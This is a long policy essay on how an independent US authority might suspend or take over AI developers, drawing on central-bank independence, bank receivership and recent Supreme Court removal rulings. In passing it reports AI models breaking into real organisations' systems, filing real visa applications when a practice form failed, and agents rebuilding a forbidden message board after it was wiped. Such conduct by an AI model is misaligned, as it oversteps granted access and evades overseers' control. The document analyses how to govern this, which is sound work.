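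Decisions build a reputation only if others can see them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used to publish its evaluations. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop, and by November it had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Without published evaluations, a developer knows how CAISI treated its own model but cannot tell whether a competitor got the same treatment.

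Drills could partly make up for the shortage of real cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to show that somebody has used or tested its power to stop a model, with independent observers present, because an untested power "is a claim, not a fact". The authority could order each developer to take a model offline for an hour at short notice and publish how long it took. This would show that a suspension works, but not that the authority is willing to anger a powerful company by suspending its model for a month.

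### Investors who react at once

On 16 July 2025, news spread that Trump was about to dismiss Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. The dollar fell and the government's long-term borrowing costs rose within the hour, and both moves largely reversed once Trump denied it. A president who pressures the central bank can therefore see the effect on the dollar and government borrowing costs the same day.

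No equivalent has emerged for AI, and the stock market would often reward the wrong decision. If a president stopped the authority from suspending a dangerous model, the developer's shares would probably go up. If he seized a well-run developer, its shares and its competitors' shares would fall. Investors would thus discourage opportunistic seizures, but they would also encourage the state to hold back when it should step in. The deterrent against seizure still has some value, given the overreach of 2026.

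Compulsory insurance could supply some of the missing half, because insurers would raise their premiums if the authority became too lenient, but they would not raise them enough. The careless developer in the earlier illustration causes an expected loss of 20. An insurer with assets of 50 can lose no more than 50, so at a 2 percent risk it would charge a premium of only about 1.

### Information that does not come from the developer

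A bank examiner can open the loan files without the bank's consent, but CAISI sees a model only if its developer allows it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers grant access one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Sexton (2026) notes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, that developers can leave the arrangement at any time.

Often the developer does not know what has happened either. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into the live systems of real organisations.

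In October, Anthropic reported another incident. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form could not load it, so it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department apparently learned what the applications were only when Anthropic told it, although they had been in its system for weeks or months.

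The White House responded by making such reports compulsory, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It described reporting as a national security obligation but named no penalty for failing to report, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Even with penalties, a developer can report only the incidents it notices, and it has a reason not to look hard for them if reporting them leads to suspension. Congress could correct for that by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself.

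This is probably the easiest of the six gaps to close. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Congress could turn those promises into a legal right of inspection. Other companies also have useful information. A cloud provider knows how much computing power a developer is using, and Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Anthropic's models in June. Somebody has to check such tips, but they don't depend on what the developer chooses to reveal.

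### People who can do the work

CAISI is the obvious American body to build on, but its budget is small. ABC News puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In a May budget study, the think tank IFP counted about $15 million for 2026, including part of a loan from another federal fund. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, while IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

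CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. The administration removed Collin Burns in April, four days after he started, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, recounted this history in a letter to the Commerce Secretary and wrote that many people blamed Burns's removal on hostility toward his former employer. The head of CAISI's parent agency has been filling in since Fall resigned. The administration has renamed CAISI to include the words "Super Intelligence".

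Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-equipped public evaluator, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority use of public supercomputers and access to leading models before release. But it is not an independent authority. It belongs to a government ministry, its chief technology officer also advises the Prime Minister, and it cannot order a developer to do anything. No country has yet combined that level of skill with protection from politicians.

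Money alone may not fix the staffing problem. IFP's budget assumes a salary of about $195,000, with more for senior researchers, but frontier developers pay their best people many times that. Testing a model is also a different job from running the company that sells it, and neither CAISI nor the British institute has run an AI company.

For suspension, though, a small staff might be enough. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, and argues that this is enough time even for a frontier model. The staff would already have tested the model before its release, and would only need to check whether one reported weakness was real.

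### A task apart from defence and foreign policy

Judging an AI model, unlike setting an interest rate, might require military secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that evaluations will produce findings that are themselves national security assets, and that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Sexton wants the evaluators to consult the intelligence agencies because classified information may change whether they judge a model safe to release.

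The Trump administration has moved the work closer to the military. At its first formal meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force chose Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design the system through which developers will report incidents. According to Rasser, Michael called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex" during the dispute in March. Anthropic would be sending embarrassing information through a system designed by a harsh critic of the company.

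Nguyen and colleagues suggest a partial separation. A small group with security clearances would tell the testers what threats to look for but would not write the tests, and everyone would agree in advance which results to publish, which to show only to the developer and which to classify. This could protect the finding that a model is dangerous. It would do less to protect the decision about what to do next, because no president would let an outside body switch off a model that the armed forces were using in a war. Congress could exempt military copies from the authority's orders, which would remove the worst conflict but leave the president to deal with the danger from those copies.

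### Friday evening

To see how these gaps would matter, suppose an independent authority has the same powers over AI developers as the FDIC has over failed banks. One developer's model has escaped from testing twice, and at 6 p.m. on a Friday the authority takes control of the company.

The authority would have to secure the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anybody who copies them and has enough chips can run the model, whereas if a departing banker copies the loan files, the borrowers still owe the money to the receiver. Copies of the weights may be in several data centres, most of them owned by other companies, so the authority would need to arrange with those companies beforehand to lock everyone out at the same moment, much as the FDIC prepares a bank's closure in secret. It would also have to look for copies that the developer does not know about. When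 OpenAI wiped a message board that its agents had been using without permission, the agents built another within days of the tests resuming.

By Saturday the company's bills are coming due. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. If the company owes $50 billion a year, it owes almost $1 billion for each week its models are switched off, more than 60 times CAISI's annual budget. The authority could cancel the contracts, as a bank receiver can, but competitors would take the chips and the company might never recover. If the authority asks the Treasury for money, elected officials regain the veto that Congress tried to take from them. Thousands of banks pay into the FDIC's fund, but half a dozen AI developers would need years to build a similar one, and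 one large failure could empty it.

If an authority took over an AI developer, the staff might leave within days. On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and within days nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board gave in, and he was back in less than a week. Those employees liked their boss and had a share sale to lose, so a takeover prompted by a real danger might go differently. Some researchers think the companies are reckless. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September saying that the developers were "gambling with our lives". People like him might stay to help, and a receiver could pay others to stay for a few months. Still, the authority would depend on the goodwill of people whom a competitor would hire the same day.

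An AI developer's customers are harder to protect than a bank's depositors, whose money is worth the same at a new bank. A company that has built its product on a particular model needs that model or one very like it. During the shutdown in June, Legion LegalTech told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. The nearest equivalent to a bridge bank would be to keep an older model running, one that had passed its tests, while the authority dealt with the dangerous one. Customers would still have a service, though a worse one.

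### Rivals who carry on

Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that if one developer stops and the others continue, it may lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. The authority can apply the same trigger to every domestic developer, but it has no power over developers in China. Rasser worries that every unpredictable interruption pushes customers toward Chinese models, which are cheaper and not far behind. Amodei himself accepts that democracies can slow down only so much if they want to keep their lead.

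Foreign competition is a better argument for doing nothing than most, and it would tempt an independent authority as well as a politician. In the illustration, suspending a careless developer's model costs 15 and removes an expected harm of 20. If a foreign rival is about to release a similar model, suspension removes only a share s of that harm. A decider who gives catastrophe its full weight then gains 20 × s from suspending the model, and will do so only if s is above 75 percent. Even the authority that weighs catastrophe twice as heavily will suspend it only if s is above about 38 percent.

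The size of s depends on the danger. Criminals who would use an American model to attack hospitals can switch to a Chinese model of equal ability, so suspending the American one achieves little. But if a model keeps escaping from its developer's computers, stopping it removes that danger regardless of what anyone does in China. Poor security is similar, because a foreign competitor would gain more from stealing the weights than from a few weeks' pause. The argument from China is therefore weakest if the authority has the narrow goal described earlier, keeping models under their developers' control. The authority could also be required to publish its estimate of how much of the danger would remain after a suspension, so that citing China would not be enough by itself.

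### Which precedent fits which measure

The further the authority goes beyond inspection and delay, the less the precedents help.

| Measure | Closest precedent | What carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and inspection | Bank examination | A legal right to look at the records | Enough inspectors who can interpret them |
| Delaying a release | Interest-rate decisions | Frequent decisions on a known timetable | A number that shows whether they were right |
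| Suspending a model | The middle tiers of prompt corrective action | Limits on the business while the owners keep it | A quick replacement for customers |
| Taking over a developer | Title II, and the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Control of a large firm without buying it | A fund, and staff who will stay |

The table omits ordinary FDIC receivership, the most successful procedure of all. It depends on finding a buyer for the failed bank over a weekend. The only buyers able to run a frontier AI developer would be its competitors or the giant technology companies that already supply it, so a sale would give a dangerous model to a new owner and leave even fewer companies in the market.

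An authority that could only delay and suspend would avoid much of the trouble in the Friday example, because it would not have to manage researchers, pay for data centres or find a buyer. Its orders could expire after a few weeks unless it renewed them with fresh evidence, which fits Sexton's view that such decisions should be temporary and as reversible as possible. The developer would still owe money for its chips and would have a strong reason to fix the problem quickly.

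The obvious weakness of ordering a developer to withdraw a model is that the developer would keep the weights and might go on using the model for its own research. The order could cover internal use as well, and the cloud companies could check that the model was off. If the developer disobeyed, a court could fine it and order those companies to cut it off. Takeover would then be necessary only if a developer could not control its model even when it tried to. In that emergency the country would need the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and a great deal of money, and elected officials control all of these.

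## Protection from dismissal, and what American law now allows

Even an authority that could only delay and suspend models would need leaders willing to anger a president. If the president can dismiss them at will, he will seldom have to, because they can guess what would get them fired and avoid doing it.

In the earlier illustration, a decider with w = 1 suspends a careless developer's model because she values suspension at 20 and its immediate cost is 15, a net gain of 5. Suppose that losing her post would matter to her as much as a public loss of 10. If she thinks suspending the model is more likely than not to get her dismissed, she will leave it running. The threat of dismissal would not make her suspend a careful developer's model, because the net loss of 13 is greater than the 10 she would lose with her post. But the president could then dismiss her and appoint somebody who would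 suspend it. The power to dismiss can therefore lead to forbearance when the decider fears for her post, and to opportunistic seizure when the president replaces her.

For-cause protection, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons, is meant to prevent both. Todd Phillips, a former FDIC official, says in American Banker's *Is regulatory independence on the way out?* that the protection lets regulators make tough or unpopular choices, much as judges can. We can learn little about its value from the research on inflation, because rich countries seldom test it. But Trump has dismissed dozens of officials who formally had this protection.

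### How the protection rose and fell

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt alleged none of them. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the limit on dismissal. The justices reasoned that the FTC did not exercise executive power, because its work resembled that of a legislature and a court. They also thought that officials could not be relied on to resist someone who could dismiss them at will.

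Congress later created dozens of agencies on this model, but in the 1980s the Supreme Court began to doubt the reasoning behind it. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court struck down protection from dismissal for the director of an agency led by one person instead of a commission.

A year later *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) extended this rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which had taken over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Shareholders had sued over a deal that sent nearly all of the two companies' profits to the Treasury. The Court-appointed lawyer defending the agency's structure argued that an agency running a private company acts as a private manager and so exercises no executive power. The justices disagreed, because the agency's powers came from a special statute, and carrying out a statute is executive work. That reasoning makes it hard to argue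 that taking over an AI developer would not be executive work too. President Biden dismissed the agency's director on the day of the ruling.

However, the Court did not cancel the deal the shareholders had challenged, because they first had to show that the unlawful protection from dismissal had harmed them. An AI developer that challenged a suspension on this ground might likewise win the constitutional argument and still have to keep its model offline.

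### Two rulings on one day

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissals six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president alone. Presidents need subordinates to help carry out the laws, he reasoned, and voters can hold a president responsible for what those subordinates do only if the president can dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, penalises companies through its own hearings and sues them in court, and Roberts counted all three as executive. In general, he wrote, an agency that carries out a law "against private parties" exercises executive power. The ruling overturned what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

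Roberts also doubted that independence removes politics from an agency's work. He argued that officials who are free of the president tend to become more dependent on Congress, citing a 2001 article by Justice Elena Kagan, one of the three dissenters.

The same day, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the Federal Reserve in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), by five votes to four. In August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, publicly accused Lisa Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Federal Reserve's board. Less than half an hour later Trump called for her resignation, and five days after that he tried to dismiss her. Trump could not dismiss Cook at will, but his grounds for dismissing her came from Pulte, whom he could dismiss at will because of *Collins*.

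The justices let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. They held that a president needs a substantial reason to dismiss a governor, and that judges can review whether he has one. Before deciding, he must also explain the evidence and tell the governor how to respond and by when. A social media post demanding that Cook resign did not meet these requirements. But the Court did not decide whether the alleged fraud would justify dismissal, so Trump may try again if he follows the procedure.

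The Court upheld the Federal Reserve's protection on historical grounds, although the government had not disputed that it was constitutional. During the Revolutionary War the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. According to Roberts, Congress realised that it had to "tie its own hands" and gave the power to create money to a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. Economists would call this a commitment device. The two national banks that followed, in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control, and Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as their successor.

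### Justice Barrett's objection

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, and saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The Federal Reserve also enforces laws against private parties and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her *Slaughter* dissent. Under the general rule, this enforcement power should be enough to let the president dismiss the Fed's governors. Barrett asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, and whether history might support other exceptions. Justice Clarence Thomas added that the early national banks regulated nobody and did not officially set monetary policy.

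Sotomayor asked why, if the founders knew that politicians should not control some government functions, this should apply only to money. Somebody defending an independent AI authority would ask the same question, since the economic argument for delegation is not specific to money. The votes are less encouraging for such an authority. *Cook* was decided by one vote, and its majority included Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had both sided with Trump in *Slaughter*. Kavanaugh relied on history and on the danger that casting doubt on the Federal Reserve would destabilise the economy, and that danger would not arise with a new agency.

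The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, or officials who only investigate and inform Congress. It also did not address protection for officials below the top of an agency.

### Would an AI authority qualify for an exception?

An authority that ordered a developer to withdraw a model would be enforcing a law against a private party, as the FTC does, however technically difficult the work was. Justice Neil Gorsuch recalled in his *Slaughter* concurrence that neutral expertise was the original argument for agencies like the FTC, and he thought that experience had soon made it look naive.

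An AI authority also has no founding-era parallel to justify protecting its heads from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), written for members of Congress, calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far and suggests that the justices might look for such a parallel before allowing another. The authority's closeness to defence would weaken the case further, since even Sotomayor accepted that Congress may not stop a president from doing his constitutional job in war and foreign affairs. For-cause protection would therefore very probably fail.

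If the Supreme Court struck down the authority's protection from dismissal, developers could be worse off than if Congress had never created the authority. When the Court finds such a protection unconstitutional, it normally removes only that provision and leaves the rest of the statute in force. Gorsuch warned that the president can now effectively use all the powers that Congress gave to agencies it believed were independent. Congress might give an AI authority the power to suspend any model because it expected the president to have no say, and the president could then gain control of that power. He could veto a repeal, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

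Congress could provide that the power to suspend models lapses if the courts strike down the heads' protection from dismissal. But a suspended developer would have a strong reason to challenge that protection, because winning would end the suspension. Even without such a clause, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expects companies to argue that an agency's powers cannot survive the loss of its independence (*Humphrey's Executor Overturned*, 2026). It would be safer to design the authority on the assumption that a president can dismiss its heads.

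### The FDIC after *Slaughter*

The FDIC's statute has never explicitly protected its board from dismissal, according to K&L Gates' *Independent Agencies Quick Guide* (2025). Lawyers could once argue that the protection was implied, because in 1958 the Supreme Court found an implied protection in the law on a commission that settled war claims. That argument is now very weak, since even an explicit protection would probably fail. Trump has already dismissed two board members of the agency that insures credit union deposits, and KBRA's *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump to remove* says the ruling affects the FDIC's leadership too. Strictly speaking, the FDIC no longer fits the definition of an independent authority.

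The FDIC has taken over thousands of banks even though its board members have no written protection from dismissal, which complicates the lesson from bank failures. Its own fund, its legal powers as receiver and the deadlines in prompt corrective action may have mattered more. But presidents long treated bank regulators as if they could not simply dismiss them, so the FDIC's record does not show how its board would act if members expected to lose their jobs for closing a bank. The next failure of a large, politically connected bank will be a better test.

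### What Congress can do about dismissal

The Supreme Court explained in *Cook* that, without for-cause protection, a fixed term only limits how long an official may serve. A rule requiring a board to have members from both parties is also weak, because the president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

Congress could instead require the president to give notice and reasons for a dismissal, which might embarrass him but would not prevent it. Congress did this for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required 30 days' notice. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them, because Trump could then have given notice and dismissed them again.

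The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could make it harder for a depleted board to act by setting a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, or by requiring more than a simple majority. For an AI authority, this would make opportunistic seizure harder, because a president could not dismiss most of the board and have the remaining members suspend a rival's model. But it would also make forbearance easier, because a president could leave the board unable to act by dismissing members.

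To guard against that, the statute could make suspension the default. If a developer reported that a model had escaped, the law would require the developer to take it offline until a full board voted to allow it back. Emptying the board would then prolong the suspension. This works only if the trigger is so clear that nobody needs to interpret it, and few dangers other than an escape would be that clear. The president could still decline to enforce the law.

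Another option is to protect a lower-ranking official, such as the chief evaluator at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Supreme Court has previously allowed protection for some officials appointed by department heads. In *SCOTUS*, the law firm Jones Day says it expects challenges to this protection too, and Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the language in *Slaughter* is "exceptionally broad". Even if the protection survived, the evaluator's superiors would need the power to overrule her. But if the law made them do so in writing, they could no longer suppress a finding without leaving a record.

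### Money, judges and published findings

Congress could let the authority charge developers fees, so that it would not need annual funding. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But such funding protects an agency only from Congress. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who was also Trump's budget director, declined to ask for the next instalment.

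Courts offer more protection, though mostly to developers. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), agencies still cannot reverse policy without support, so a developer could challenge a suspension that lacked evidence. Congress could also require a federal judge to approve any suspension longer than a few days. Federal judges serve for life, and a president cannot dismiss them. The judge would need a short deadline, like the 24 hours allowed under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act. The judge might still defer to officials on national security, as the appeals court did in Anthropic's case.

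A decision not to step in is much harder to challenge in court. Judges generally let the executive branch decide which violations to pursue, and *Slaughter* treats that choice as central to executive power. Anyone suing to have a model suspended would also have to show a concrete injury, which is difficult before a catastrophe.

Deadlines are easier to enforce. Environmental groups have often won court orders making the Environmental Protection Agency take decisions that the law required it to take by a certain date. Congress could give an AI authority 30 days after an incident to decide whether the developer had met a trigger, and require it to publish its reasons. A court could then order the authority to decide, but not to decide in favour of suspension.

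The finding could also come from a separate body that works for Congress, like the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. This body would test models, announce whether one had met a trigger and leave the response to the president. *Slaughter* leaves some room for agencies that only investigate and inform, although that room is narrow, according to the National Law Review.

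Trump has already tested such arrangements by trying to dismiss Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who works within the Library of Congress. The Supreme Court has let her stay for now without ruling on the merits, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A published finding would reveal when officials chose not to suspend a model, though it would not oblige them to act. Such openness seems to have helped in Britain before 1997. A published finding would be less effective against seizure, since a president could ignore a finding that a model was safe. Requiring both a published finding and a judge's approval before a long suspension would give developers considerably more protection than they had in June, when a single letter was enough.

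### The Federal Reserve, the states or an amendment

Congress might consider giving the job to the Federal Reserve, since only the Federal Reserve has kept its protection from dismissal, but doing so would invite a legal challenge. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could assign the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with only a weak connection to monetary policy. Jones Day reads this as a prohibition. The wording does not go that far, but supervising AI developers has very little to do with setting interest rates. A lawsuit could also reopen the argument about the Federal Reserve's existing tasks. In addition, the Federal Reserve has no particular skill in testing AI models.

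A state could create an authority whose heads the president cannot dismiss, because his power of dismissal covers only federal officials. California would be the obvious place, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. But Congress could override state law, and federal agencies might refuse to share classified information with a state authority. Liu and Ngo's results on bank closures suggest that the authority would also need protection from the state's own governor.

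A constitutional amendment would settle the matter, but it normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and then approval by 38 states. The states last finished ratifying an amendment in 1992, and Congress had proposed that one in 1789.

### Countries where a statute is enough

In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the legislature can protect any official it likes from dismissal. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the bank can dismiss its governor only on grounds such as long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness, and only with the finance minister's consent. British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so Parliament could give the AI Security Institute power over developers and protect its head in the same way.

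A later Parliament could repeal that protection by an ordinary majority, which the government usually has. In the United States the president can dismiss an authority's heads in a day, but abolishing the authority would take an act of Congress, which a minority of senators can usually block. Developers in Britain would therefore have to consider whether the authority would survive the next election, and those in the United States whether the authority's heads would soon be dismissed.

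## When elected officials overrule the authority

Elected officials can stop an authority without dismissing anyone. They can cancel its decision, rewrite its statute or get the result they want by other means. A developer therefore has to guess both how the authority would decide and whether the decision would last.

### Does delegation only move the problem?

McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) turned this into an objection to the theory of delegation itself. A government that cannot commit to low inflation also cannot commit to leaving the central bank alone or to enforcing a contract like Walsh's. Such contracts, McCallum wrote, "merely relocate" the motive for breaking the promise. An AI authority would face the same difficulty, because a government tempted not to suspend a dangerous model is just as tempted to cancel the authority's suspension.

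McCallum also argued that nothing forces a central bank to give in to the temptation to inflate, so it may keep inflation low without a binding rule. But a sensible minister could do the same, so this argument does little to support delegation.

The usual reply is that officials lose something by taking power back. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, added such a loss to the standard model by letting the government change the central banker's incentives after the public had formed its expectations. Delegation achieves nothing if the government loses nothing by making the change. If it does lose something, inflation ends up lower than it would otherwise be, though no finite loss removes the whole inflation bias. Jensen also found that delegation makes a lost reputation less damaging, so a government has less reason to keep its word and the ideal policy becomes harder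 to sustain.

Later work is more favourable to delegation. *Credibility of optimal monetary delegation: do we really need prohibitive reappointment costs?* points out that a central banker can also build a reputation, and questions whether the cost must then be prohibitive. According to *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, suitable incentive schemes can produce zero inflation in economies that discount the future too heavily to achieve it otherwise. This is encouraging for AI, because the official in the earlier illustration is also short-sighted.

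How hard it is for politicians to take power back depends partly on how many people must agree. Political scientists use the term "veto player" for anyone who must consent to a change of policy. In *The Limits of Delegation*, Keefer and Stasavage (2003) argue that a central bank is less likely to be overruled when there are several veto players, because one of them will often prefer the bank's decision to whatever the others would replace it with. They found that delegation did more for credibility, and politicians interfered less, in countries with several veto players, especially if those players disagreed. In an earlier article, *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments* (2002), they argued that veto players make no such difference to the credibility of a promise to hold the exchange rate fixed. This may be because a finance minister can usually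 abandon a fixed rate without asking a legislature.

By this measure an American AI authority would be hard to abolish, since a minority of senators could usually block the repeal. Veto players would protect its decisions less well, because a president needs nobody's consent to telephone the authority's head and press for a different decision. If the head gives in, the same divisions in Congress make the change hard to reverse.

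### How costly should an override be?

Suppose the short-sighted official from the earlier illustration, with w = 0.5, can overrule the authority but would lose 8 in votes, time and goodwill by doing so. In the first case, with a 2 percent risk and a suspension cost of 15, the authority suspends the model because it values suspension at 20. The official values suspension at only 10, so he would gain 5 by overruling. He lets the decision stand because that gain is less than the 8 he would lose.

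Now suppose the risk is 5 percent and suspension costs 40, because hospitals and banks depend on the model. The authority values suspension at 50, so it again suspends the model. The official values suspension at only 25, so the official overrules the authority and gains 15. If the developer can foresee this, it has no reason to buy precautions.

The official gains more from overruling the authority as the stakes rise, but his loss from doing so stays at 8, so the authority is least credible when the most is at stake. The promise not to overrule it fails for models that are both dangerous and hard to do without, which gives a developer a reason to make itself indispensable. High risk alone is not enough, because at a 5 percent risk and a loss of 15 from suspension, the official would want the model suspended too.

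Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, showed in 1992 that making overrides impossible would be a mistake in monetary policy. In her model, a government appoints a conservative central banker but can overrule or dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. A positive but finite penalty works better than no penalty, which would make the appointment pointless, or an infinite one, which would leave the country stuck with the banker's preferences even in an extreme crisis, when they do most harm.

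The same is true in the illustration if the authority weighs catastrophe twice as heavily as the public does. It would then suspend all three models below, including one that the public would rather keep.

| Model | Expected harm | Cost of suspension | Society's gain from suspension | Official's gain from overruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent risk, fairly useful | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 percent risk, very useful | 50 | 40 | 10 | 15 |
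| 3 percent risk, nearly indispensable | 30 | 50 | −20 | 35 |

With an override cost of 8, the official overrules the authority on the indispensable model, but also on the one with a 5 percent risk. A cost of 20 gives the right result every time. If nobody can overrule the authority, society loses 20 on the last model. No legislature can set a political cost this precisely. A finite cost also works less well here than in Lohmann's model, where the government wants what is best for the public once the crisis has begun. The official in the illustration counts only half the harm, so he overrules some good decisions as well as bad ones.

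There is some evidence that a central bank can be too independent. Hansen, in *The Economic Consequences of Banking Crises*, found that banking crises raised unemployment more and reduced credit and share prices more when central banks were more independent, which he attributes to a narrow focus on inflation. An AI authority told to consider only catastrophe might be just as slow to notice the harm that a suspension it ordered was doing to hospitals.

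Lohmann's model also predicts that overrides will be rare. Lohmann (2003) explains in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that the central banker knows roughly when the government would step in and gives way just enough to prevent it. Suppose that the authority could withdraw the AI model with a 5 percent risk from only some of its users, and that each share of the users accounts for the same share of the danger and the cost. Overruling a full suspension is worth 15 to the official, so overruling a suspension that covers 53 percent of the users is worth just under 8. The authority can go that far without being overruled. Anyone counting overrides would find none and might conclude that the authority was fully independent, although the threat of an override had kept the AI model available to nearly half of its users.

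### Override clauses in the open

Several countries have laws that let the government overrule the central bank. New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 let the government order the bank to pursue a different goal for up to twelve months, but the order had to be public.

Canada adopted its clause after a bitter quarrel between the government and James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada. In 1961 the government objected to his tight monetary policy and asked him to resign, but he refused. The House of Commons passed a bill declaring his post vacant. The Senate rejected it after a committee heard his defence, and Coyne then resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, accepted the job on the understanding that the government was ultimately responsible for monetary policy and would have to give a formal instruction if it disagreed with the bank. Parliament put this into law in 1967.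 The finance minister must consult the governor before issuing a written directive specifying what the bank must do and for how long, and the government must publish the directive. A governor who received one would be widely expected to resign.

In Britain, the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury issue an order giving the bank instructions on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and even with their approval it expires after three months.

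No government has used any of these clauses. By Lohmann's reasoning, this could be because governments respect the banks or because the banks yield before an order is issued, and we cannot tell which from the absence of orders. But the Canadian clause has had one clear benefit, which is that it makes it harder for the minister to blame the bank's policy entirely on the governor when speaking to voters, because a minister who issues no directive has in effect accepted that policy.

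The clauses differ in when the government may act. The Canadian minister needs only a disagreement, while the British Treasury must claim an emergency, which it can define for itself. *Inflation Range Targets with Hard Edges* proposes a stricter rule, under which the central bank would be completely independent as long as inflation stayed within a set range. If a large shock pushed inflation outside that range, the government could overrule the bank unless the bank changed its policy to meet the government's concerns. The AI equivalent might allow an override only if a suspension had lasted more than 30 days or had cut off emergency services. These conditions are much easier to check than a claim that national security is at stake.

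The European Union has a different arrangement for failing banks. When its Single Resolution Board decides to wind up or restructure a bank, it sends the plan to the European Commission, which has 24 hours to endorse it or object. Within the first 12 hours, the Commission can also ask the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, to object that the plan is not in the public interest. If nobody objects in time, the plan takes effect. If the Council objects on that ground, the bank goes into ordinary national insolvency, so its owners gain little by lobbying the ministers. In June 2017 the Board used this procedure to sell Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, to its competitor Santander for one euro, and the Commission endorsed the plan the same morning.

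In Europe, the authority's decision therefore takes effect unless officials object, whereas under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act a Treasury Secretary can block a takeover by not signing. The European default looks better for an AI authority, because an official who wanted a dangerous model to keep running would have to object by name and within a day, knowing that the developer might face another measure instead.

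American law limits how far Congress could copy the British clause. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law and presenting it to the president. Congress could still provide that a presidential override expires after 28 days unless a new law extends it. A president would probably sign a law extending his own override, but both houses would have to pass it first.

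### Repeal, money, appointments and other powers

A government that dislikes an open order can change the authority itself. This has been uncommon for central banks. According to Binder (2024), in *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence*, about 1.5 percent of central banks a year lost some legal independence between 2010 and 2012. A paper by Sylvester Eijffinger and Jakob de Haan, published by the Frankfurt research institute IMFS (2026), cites a count of 35 reforms since 2016 that increased legal independence and 7 that reduced it.

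When a government does change the law, it has often been putting pressure on the central bank for some time. In Argentina, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner began using the central bank's reserves to pay for public spending in 2010, and the bank's governor resigned. Two years later, when the bank had already lost that dispute, her government removed the legal limits on using the reserves this way and gave the bank growth and "financial stability" as goals alongside stable prices.

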